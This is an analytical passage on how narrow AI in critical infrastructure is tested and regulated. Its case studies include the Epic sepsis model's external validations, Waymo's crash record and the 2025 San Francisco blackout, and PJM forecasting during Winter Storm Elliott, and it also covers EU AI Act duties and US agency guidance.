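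No test results from TAIGR, AMARANTH, Mjölnir or Stormbreaker appear to be public as of October 2026. Stormbreaker is only three months old, so its lack of published results means little. AMARANTH has had more than a year to produce results, and the workshop's participants described an urgent need.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers and vendors might stay away if a failed test became public. But when testing is voluntary and private, a vendor with a weak product can skip it or withhold the result. A vendor could also adjust its model until it passes a known set of attacks, then advertise only the final score. The laboratories could reduce these problems without naming anyone by publishing how many models they tested, under what conditions, and how many failed.

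NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a white paper from the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, proposes a more open arrangement in which regional bodies would coordinate field trials of new technologies, including AI, and turn the results into guidance for the whole industry. NERC's subcommittee describes the idea only as a high-level concept.

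Europe's AI4REALNET project is more open in that outsiders can check results from its grid challenge. The challenge gives entrants a common benchmark, and the team that entered the optimization-based controller could publish both its scores and the flaw it had exploited. However, these results come from a simulator and involve no commercial product.

### Linking power to communications

Sandia's laboratory tests come closest to reproducing the coupling between a grid and its communications network, because a slow data link affected what the controller did to the simulated grid. But an artificial delay is a milder test than a real blackout, which can also cut power to the communications equipment.

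The Department of Energy's Secure Pathways for Resilient Communications program is building a testbed that combines grid and communications infrastructure across several national laboratories. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the connections with the Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Idaho laboratories are complete. The program is meant to compare secure communications designs, not to test AI, but an evaluator could presumably add a learned controller to the testbed, cut power to part of the communications network and observe how the controller responds.

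CyPhyAI, another of Sandia's newly funded projects, will need a test of this kind. Its goal is an AI system that prevents cascading outages by selecting responses to attacks and possibly carrying them out itself.

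## Deployed systems: outcome studies and incidents

A deployed model's record can reveal problems that no tester thought to include, because the model encounters whatever patients, traffic and weather occur, not just the faults engineers chose for a testbed. Two narrow systems have detailed public records: a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, and the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. Researchers have measured the performance of both over long periods of ordinary use, and the robotaxis have also been through a major power cut.

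### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is advisory, so a high score only triggers an alert. Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

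*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of a model that hundreds of US hospitals were already using. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

The researchers' main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gave a random patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers measured 0.63.

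Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. That looks like a correct prediction in an offline test but is useless as a warning. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

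Wong and colleagues found that, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. Flagging 18% of hospitalizations at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33%, which is better than chance, but not by much. Only about 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

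The model was supposed to help most with patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated too late. It flagged 183 of them, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen many patients, and that hospitals tune the threshold before they use the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients as a benefit. Whether finding them justifies alerts on nearly 7,000 hospitalizations depends on how long each check takes and what else the staff would have done with that time.

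Michigan's result doesn't hold everywhere. External validations of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that range comes from differences in method, but a hospital still couldn't safely assume Epic's figures applied to its own patients.

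### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trains it on each hospital's own patients using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The original model kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

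| | Original model, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Original model, four health systems | Revised model, four health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The Michigan study used a different definition of sepsis, so only the last two columns are directly comparable. In those, the revised model did better at every site. Its AUCs were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, which suggests Epic had fixed the worst problem with its earlier testing.

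A hospital still couldn't trust the model without testing it locally. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. All four health systems also adjusted the model to their own historical data before using it, so the results don't show how it performs without that adjustment.

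In the table, a prediction counts as correct if the patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, possibly days earlier. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient will be in danger soon. When the researchers counted a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, 3% to 5% of high scores were correct. Staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case they caught.

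The model's accuracy is also harder to measure once doctors are using it. The study identified infections partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. A patient could then be counted as having sepsis partly because the model raised an alert. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions of the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study wasn't designed to test whether the model reduced deaths.

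One limitation of the revised model is that, in a patient's first hour, it doesn't give reliable scores without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their results had arrived. These patients made up about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how fast they run the test, partly because of patient volume and access to a laboratory. When the emergency department is full or the laboratory system is down, more patients would presumably go without a usable score, and staff would have less time to notice. The reported AUC would not reflect this because it leaves those patients out.

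By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, but the first large multicenter validation didn't appear until February 2026. Four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### Waymo's crash record

Researchers, including some outside Waymo, have evaluated the company's robotaxis more thoroughly. The cars operate at Level 4, with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had driven 170.7 million miles this way by the end of 2025.

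The main peer-reviewed comparison of driverless and human crash rates is Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and compared Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks across 11 crash types. The benchmarks were based on police-reported crashes and state data on miles driven. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on automated vehicle crashes.

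Robotaxi crashes are difficult to compare with human drivers' crashes because the companies and the drivers don't report the same ones. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, that included almost any physical contact. Human drivers typically have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above about $1,000, and they leave around half of all crashes unreported.

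Kusano and colleagues dealt with this partly by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. They also looked separately at severe crashes, which people are more likely to report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, consider adding the estimate reasonable but point out that it assumes the crashes people don't report are similar to the minor crashes companies do report.

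Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, read companies' written descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed cases where no two agreed. Of 736 crashes, they judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable.

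That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 200 crashes, so the true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected around 136 reportable crashes. The study is still a preprint, but its method is different enough from Waymo's to make it valuable support.

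### Objections to the crash comparison

Companies write the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read, and these descriptions omit some details. Jang tested this with a language model that used the same kind of federal reports to judge whether crashes were reportable. In 512 of the reports, another part of the form named a police agency. For 46% of those crashes, the description didn't mention the police and the model judged the crash not reportable. If Teoh and colleagues had similarly missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true number would be 128, and its rate of such crashes would still be 36% below the human rate.

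The comparison of injuries has a different problem, because many driverless cars (52% in Jang's study) have no passenger when they crash. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so some of the apparent safety advantage isn't due to driving. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless-car crashes Jang compared and 66% of the human-driver crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the original difference. This doesn't affect the overall crash rate, but it makes the IIHS finding of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile harder to interpret.

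Results also varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026), which calls the human standard "way too low" in its headline, cautions that the San Francisco result may come from inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report. The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and exhausted ones, so a city choosing between robotaxis and more buses would need a different comparison.

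Researchers can't extend any of this evidence to Waymo's competitors. US law doesn't require robotaxi companies to publish how far their cars drive, and Waymo does so voluntarily. Without mileage from the others, researchers can count their crashes but can't calculate their crash rates.

Jang also found that driverless cars were often standing still when a crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. A stationary car rarely hits anything, so stopping when in doubt generally improves a company's crash statistics, but it can cause serious problems if hundreds of cars do it at once.

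### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some during rides.

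Waymo's software is designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it has interpreted the situation correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Confirmation requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in groups.

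Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20, so every car gets an answer almost immediately. If an outage raises the number of requests to 90 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars each minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait ten minutes in the road, even though the driving software and the staff are performing as they did before.

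Testing one car at one dark signal, even thousands of times, would not reveal the problem, because the cars all depended on the same group of people and slowed down together. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. That success was evidence only about outages small enough for the staff to keep up.

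Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to move particular cars first. It warned that this is hard to manage if the company treats each car as independent.

Crash statistics could not have predicted any of this, and a lower crash rate would not necessarily have meant that Waymo's fleet was better prepared for the outage. A car that stops and blocks a lane isn't counted as a crash, and if it delays an ambulance, the resulting harm happens elsewhere and isn't counted either. A crash rate also pools miles from many different days, while the backlog depended on how many cars needed help in the same few hours.

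It is less clear how much the loss of mobile phone service contributed. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and focuses on the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. In its account, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention phone networks. Hiring more remote staff would help with a backlog but not with a car that can't reach them.

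Waymo's main change was to start sending its cars information about regional outages. This could help in both situations, because the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively and presumably request help less often. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained. In its post, Waymo doesn't say how many cars had stopped, how long they had waited or how it tested the update.

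Improving the response to this outage is also easier than preparing for the next emergency. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut power and communications, block roads and send out many more emergency vehicles at once. A car that had received a message about a regional outage would still need somewhere safe to go.

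Waymo could test much of this without waiting for a disaster. It could simulate its whole fleet during an outage, with limited remote staff and a growing share of the cars disconnected, and measure how long an ambulance would take to get through. The results would usefully supplement its crash statistics.

### Winter Storm Elliott

The San Francisco outage started with one fire. Winter Storm Elliott brought a cold snap to the eastern United States from 23 to 25 December 2022, and electricity demand exceeded the forecast while power plants failed.

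PJM, which operates the largest US grid, had forecast demand of almost 127 gigawatts for the afternoon of 23 December and expected to have 156 gigawatts of capacity, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. The temperature fell much faster than expected. Demand exceeded the forecast by 10%, or about 13 gigawatts, and power plants began to shut down in the cold. More than 90% of them gave PJM less than an hour's notice or none. By the early hours of 24 December, 57 gigawatts of capacity was out of service.

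The forecast for the following morning was also too low. A presentation by Paul Sotkiewicz on PJM's performance in the storm includes a forecast made at 5:45 a.m. on 23 December for 8 a.m. the next day. It predicted 119,745 megawatts, which was 8.62%, or roughly 11,000 megawatts, too low.

PJM's emergency measures also fell short. Companies that arrange for customers to use less power in an emergency had told PJM they could cut 7,400 megawatts on 24 December, but they cut only 2,400, according to Utility Dive. The 5,000-megawatt gap was almost half the forecast error.

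Better demand forecasts would have helped PJM's operators, mainly by giving them a reason to prepare more plants earlier. But the operators needed a warning about plant outages even more, because the outages were about five times as large as the demand forecast error.

The failures also had a shared cause. Gas plants accounted for 70% of the unplanned outages (PA Environment Daily, *PJM Interconnection Reports Higher Percentage Of Natural Gas-Fired Electric Generation Outages*, 2023), and the storm froze natural gas supplies (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott*, 2023). An evaluator who sampled forecast errors and plant failures independently would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

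PJM avoided cutting off customers, but it had to use several emergency procedures and ask the public to save electricity, according to the American Public Power Association. Two nearby affiliated utilities in Kentucky, LG&E and KU, ordered rolling blackouts in response to an energy emergency for the first time in their history.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) explained the causes in an order that drew on FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Some of the Kentucky utilities' own plants had failed or were producing less than usual. The utilities also lost imported power and the backup capacity they shared with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large federal power company. Both losses resulted from unplanned plant outages while demand was rising in PJM's and TVA's areas. Even a perfect forecast of Kentucky's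 demand would not have predicted the loss of power from neighboring systems.

The 2022 storm is a test that any forecasting model should have to pass. It combined a rapid temperature drop with a holiday weekend and produced record demand for December, so a model that learns from past days would have had few similar days to draw on. The storm can't be counted as a failure of narrow AI, because it is unclear whether PJM's forecasts that year came from machine-learned models.

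PJM's later results show that accurate forecasts over a month don't guarantee accurate forecasts during a storm. In November 2025, its peak forecasts had an average error of 1.17%, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. During a storm in late January 2026, its errors were relatively high again, but this time it overestimated demand. PJM therefore couldn't solve the problem by raising every cold-weather forecast, and one past storm isn't enough to test a new model.

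A better test would use the 2022 records. A utility could give a forecasting model only the weather data that operators had at each hour, then run the model's forecasts through a simulation in which the same plants fail and the neighbors cut their exports. This would show whether the forecasts would have given operators enough warning to avoid blackouts, which a percentage error doesn't measure.

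### What incident reports record

Incident records can provide evidence about AI only if they note when AI was involved. NHTSA's rule on automated vehicles requires companies to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so researchers know which crashes to study.

Even this record takes a lot of work to use. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports but found only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and several companies had sometimes reported the same crash. They warn that reading every description won't remain practical as the number of robotaxis grows. Jang's language model could process the descriptions much faster, but it identified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time, and irrelevant changes to the text changed whether it classified a crash as reportable in about 18% of cases.

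Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. The search therefore misses Cruise's driverless crashes.

Towing is also a misleading sign of serious damage, because robotaxi companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves after a minor bump. In Jang's full data set, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

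The largest gap in the incident record is that the federal reporting rule covers only crashes, so Waymo's stationary cars in San Francisco would appear in it only if something hit them or they contributed to a crash. A reporting rule for stoppages would need to cover how many vehicles stopped, for how long, and whether they blocked emergency services.

For other kinds of infrastructure, it is unclear how many incident forms include a question about AI. Suppose a learned model underestimates demand and operators have to cut off customers. A report could correctly list the cause as insufficient generation without mentioning the forecast. To determine how the model contributed, an investigator would need its inputs, its outputs, the version in use and a record of what the operators did with its advice. The company might already have deleted some of these.

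Neither of the outages described above began with AI. A fire caused the one in San Francisco, where robotaxis made the consequences worse, and extreme cold caused the power shortages during Elliott. If investigators have never traced a large outage to an AI model, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model's contribution could easily go unrecorded.

The consulting firm Gartner (2026) nevertheless predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release gives a plausible but hypothetical example, in which a model misclassifies high demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The release cites no actual case and gives no method or probability for the prediction. It refers clients to a separate report for more information.

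Without a probability, it is hard to know how alarming the prediction should be. If each of the G20's 19 individual countries had an independent 5% chance of such a shutdown by the deadline, the chance of at least one would be about 62%, so the prediction could be more likely than not to come true even if the risk to any one country were fairly low. Gartner also doesn't define how large or how long a shutdown would have to be, or who would decide that AI had caused it. The prediction is a reasonable prompt for a test scenario, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate of risk.

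Some of Gartner's advice is sensible regardless. It recommends testing changes on a full-scale simulation before installing them, being able to undo them quickly, and having an override or "kill-switch" that only authorized operators can use. Such a switch helps only if the system is safe with the AI off. In San Francisco, the problem was Waymo cars that had stopped driving, and the company still had to move them out of the way.

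## What laws and standards require and what official reviews found

A law could require tests of an AI model alone, of the installation around it (equipment, data links and staff), or of the coupled system while neighboring installations are also failing. From December 2027, the European Union will require companies to test some infrastructure models before use. American operators must follow general safety rules, but the advice specific to AI is voluntary. Neither the EU nor the United States expressly requires a test of the coupled system with a narrow model in it.

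### Which infrastructure models the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main testing duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that qualify, and its infrastructure entry covers safety components in six areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists these as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That entry leaves out hospitals, banks and railways, though other parts of the Act cover some of their systems.

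In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the system has to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a physical danger or limiting the damage. Systems that only improve efficiency or provide information don't count. The draft gives examples on both sides of the line:

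| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in data on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand to optimize the grid, if separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance, if existing safety systems work independently |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analyzing traffic without directly changing how anyone manages it |
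| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing center | Predicting network load |

The operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. This distinction makes sense for failures that stay local but works less well for common-mode failures. Fifty small utilities with the same faulty model could together affect as many people as one large company.

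Demand forecasting is the most doubtful exclusion. If a forecast is 10% too low in a cold snap, people may lose their heating even though every relay and circuit breaker works correctly.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended the Act and may have changed the answer. It states that a system used solely for purposes such as optimizing performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A load forecast could arguably be used solely for such a purpose and still endanger health and safety if it failed.

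The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came before this amendment. They aren't binding, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What providers will have to test

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Before the system is sold or first used, the provider has to define metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The test data have to reflect the setting where customers will use the system, and the instructions have to state the system's accuracy.

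The Act doesn't name a metric or a pass mark. Unless a technical standard ruled it out, a provider could choose the mean error over a year, which would hide large errors during a cold snap.

Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest to addressing coupling. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults in their environment, including those caused by interaction with other systems. The article doesn't specify a test scenario, so a strict regulator could read it as a reason to test a grid's anomaly detector while half its sensors have stopped reporting and the communications network is losing power, while a lenient one could accept a test with a few missing readings.

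The Act also requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, override the output and bring the system to a safe stop. But a stop that is safe for the software may not be safe for the infrastructure. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped safely but blocked traffic.

For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests. Epic's sepsis model shows why this matters, because the company reported much better results than the University of Michigan found. Outside checks have drawbacks, especially in a field with few qualified testers, but a provider with a weak product has the most reason to choose an easy test.

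Operators have lighter duties than providers under the Act, but they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator work out what a model contributed to a blackout, which is often unclear from incident reports. The provider must keep monitoring performance after sale and, where relevant, analyze how its system interacts with other AI systems. The Act explicitly includes this analysis in its rules for monitoring after deployment, when a coupled failure could already cause harm.

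The Act requires providers to report any "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether a power cut that ended after six hours would count as irreversible is debatable. Providers must also report incidents that cause death, serious injury or serious property damage, so they would still have to report many of the worst cases.

Providers can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. The Act generally exempts testing and development before sale, but not real-world tests, according to a copy of its text from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company would therefore have to follow the Act's rules for such trials if it tested a voltage controller on a live grid, but normally not if it tested one in a simulation.

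A model can also become high-risk after its sale, for example if a utility buys a load forecaster for planning and later lets it cut off customers automatically. The utility could then take on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amendments, the original provider would have to describe the model's known limitations and failure modes and allow technical access for testing. But the provider can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility would then have to find the failure modes itself.

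### December 2027 for infrastructure, August 2028 for products

The European Union postponed the start of the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act will largely not apply to vehicles, aircraft, trains and now machinery, for which lawmakers rely on each sector's safety rules. Future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements for machinery by August 2028.

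The postponement also affects systems that operators install in the meantime. The duties apply to a system already on the market or in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A grid operator that starts using a controller in November 2027 could keep it for decades without the provider meeting the new requirements. The provider of a controller that first goes on sale in January 2028 would have to meet them.

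Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is less clear how much a model can be retrained before its design counts as significantly changed. That could matter a great deal for load-forecasting models, which utilities retrain as demand patterns shift.

### The American review of risk assessments

In October 2023, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering all 16 official sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared them with six steps that it had drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports these results:

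| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | Some details, such as sources, in the other two |
| List uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | All but one omitted likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure combining severity and likelihood |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One assessment had none |
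| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

Most assessments described how severe the effects could be but not how likely they were, which made it hard to set priorities. Suppose a faulty forecast would cost $10 million and happen once in ten years, while a faulty grid controller would cost $200 million and happen once in 1,000 years. The forecast's expected cost is $1 million a year and the controller's is $200,000, but ranking them by severity alone would put the controller first. An agency might still fix the controller first, because one huge loss is harder to recover from, but it should know that the forecast has the higher expected cost.

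The agencies had reasonable excuses. They had 90 days, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hadn't asked for likelihoods in its template. Officials also told GAO there was little historical data on AI in these sectors. Any single probability for a cascading failure that has never happened would be mostly a guess, though even a wide range would help an agency distinguish a yearly problem from one expected every few centuries.

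GAO reviewed these documents, not the AI systems, so even a perfect result would not have shown that anyone had tested a model. At least one assessment recommended testing, backup systems and a kill switch. GAO did not identify which sector produced which assessment because the information could be sensitive, so the review can't show whether power and water did better or worse than other sectors.

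According to DHS's summary of the assessments, sectors had mainly adopted AI for functions that were already partly automated. This is mildly reassuring because operators may still have an older automatic system to fall back on.

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the gaps in its guidance and share the updated version with all the agencies. DHS agreed and planned to finish by 31 March 2025. According to GAO, the recommendation was still open in February 2026, and the estimated completion date had moved to 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy under a March 2025 executive order. President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, which ended the requirement for annual assessments days before the second round was due.

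### Grid standards and NIST's framework

As of October 2026, none of NERC's mandatory grid reliability standards appears to be specific to AI, but the standards still cover much of what AI might disrupt. For example, the transmission planning standard requires planners to simulate the loss of lines, generators and certain combinations of equipment. These simulations already test a coupled system, but only within the power grid.

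Such a planning study usually assumes a level of demand and how operators will respond, while an offline test of a load forecaster assumes the grid's condition. As a result, neither covers a bad forecast that coincides with the loss of several power plants. Planners could fix this by adding forecast errors from past storms to the studies they already run, which would probably be easier than developing a separate AI standard.

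The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organizations measure a system's performance in conditions similar to actual use and show that it can fail safely when operating beyond what it has learned. Both recommendations suit infrastructure well, but the framework is voluntary and lets each organization decide which conditions to test and how much risk to accept. Two utilities could therefore both follow it and run tests of very different difficulty.

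### Nine agencies' advice on operational technology

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers narrow machine-learning models as well as language models and agents.

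The guidance recommends that operators test in stages. They should start on equipment set aside for tests, where a rough setup allows quick changes, and move to more realistic tests, including hardware-in-the-loop testing, as the system matures. They should connect the system to live operations only after these tests, and continue testing it there. This process tests the whole installation, not just the model. The guidance doesn't define how much testing is enough at each stage.

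CISA and its partners also recommend that operators:

- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- keep staff trained to run equipment without AI
- ask vendors for the ability to switch off AI features and to work without a constant internet connection
- limit active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice
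- keep language models away from safety decisions

The guidance's table of risks lists a greater chance of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" and refers operators to the advice on testing and failsafes. But the testing advice doesn't cover failures in neighboring systems. It also doesn't include a trial of returning to manual control in the middle of an emergency, which would be the most useful test of whether that return works.

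A fictional example in the guidance shows how easily an evaluation can focus on the wrong error. An operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could do far more harm. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. If the generators had been down for 100 hours a year, cutting that to 75 would meet the downtime target, even if all 75 hours fell in one cold week.

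In their guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators to learn how often a model raises false alarms and misses real faults. Existing technical standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems rather than physical equipment, so they give operators limited help. The three standards documents that the guidance highlights all concern security.

The guidance creates no legal obligations. A utility could still use a contract to require a vendor to provide the tests the guidance describes, but a small utility may not have the bargaining power to insist. The US national laboratories' testing programs are also voluntary for vendors.

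### Do general safety rules already cover AI?

A common argument is that AI needs few rules of its own because operators are responsible for reliable service whatever software they use. One advantage of this approach is that a duty to keep the grid stable applies whether forecasts come from a spreadsheet, a neural network or a person, so nobody has to argue over what counts as AI or as a safety component. The duty also covers the whole installation, while AI rules can encourage companies to focus on the model.

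The European Union partly accepts this argument. Its amendments let the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection, so a medical device maker would not have to test the same thing under both laws.

But general duties often have gaps where operators use narrow AI. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its advice. The hospital then has to decide how much testing is enough. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking government approval before sale. Those standards apply to individual vehicles, so even a strict test would not reveal that hundreds of robotaxis depend on the same remote staff.

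| Rule or guidance | Is it binding? | What has to be tested, or should be |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure uses | From 2 December 2027 | The AI system, with some attention to the installation |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | The device, including its AI |
| NERC planning standard | Yes | The coupled power grid, but not the AI model |
| US medical device rules | Yes, if the software is legally a device | The device for its intended use |
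| US vehicle safety standards | Yes, through self-certification | The individual vehicle |
| NIST framework | No | The AI system in conditions similar to use |
| CISA guidance | No | The installation, in stages |

Under existing rules, regulators can usually hold someone accountable if a utility's AI causes a blackout. The rules are less effective at ensuring that someone checks for such problems beforehand, especially problems that would appear only if several companies' systems failed together and each company had met its own obligations.

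### A stress test for financial AI

The proposal that addresses coupling most directly comes from finance. In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized regulators for waiting to see how AI risks develop. It called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, in which regulators give firms the same bad scenario, such as a market crash, and examine how the firms would cope.

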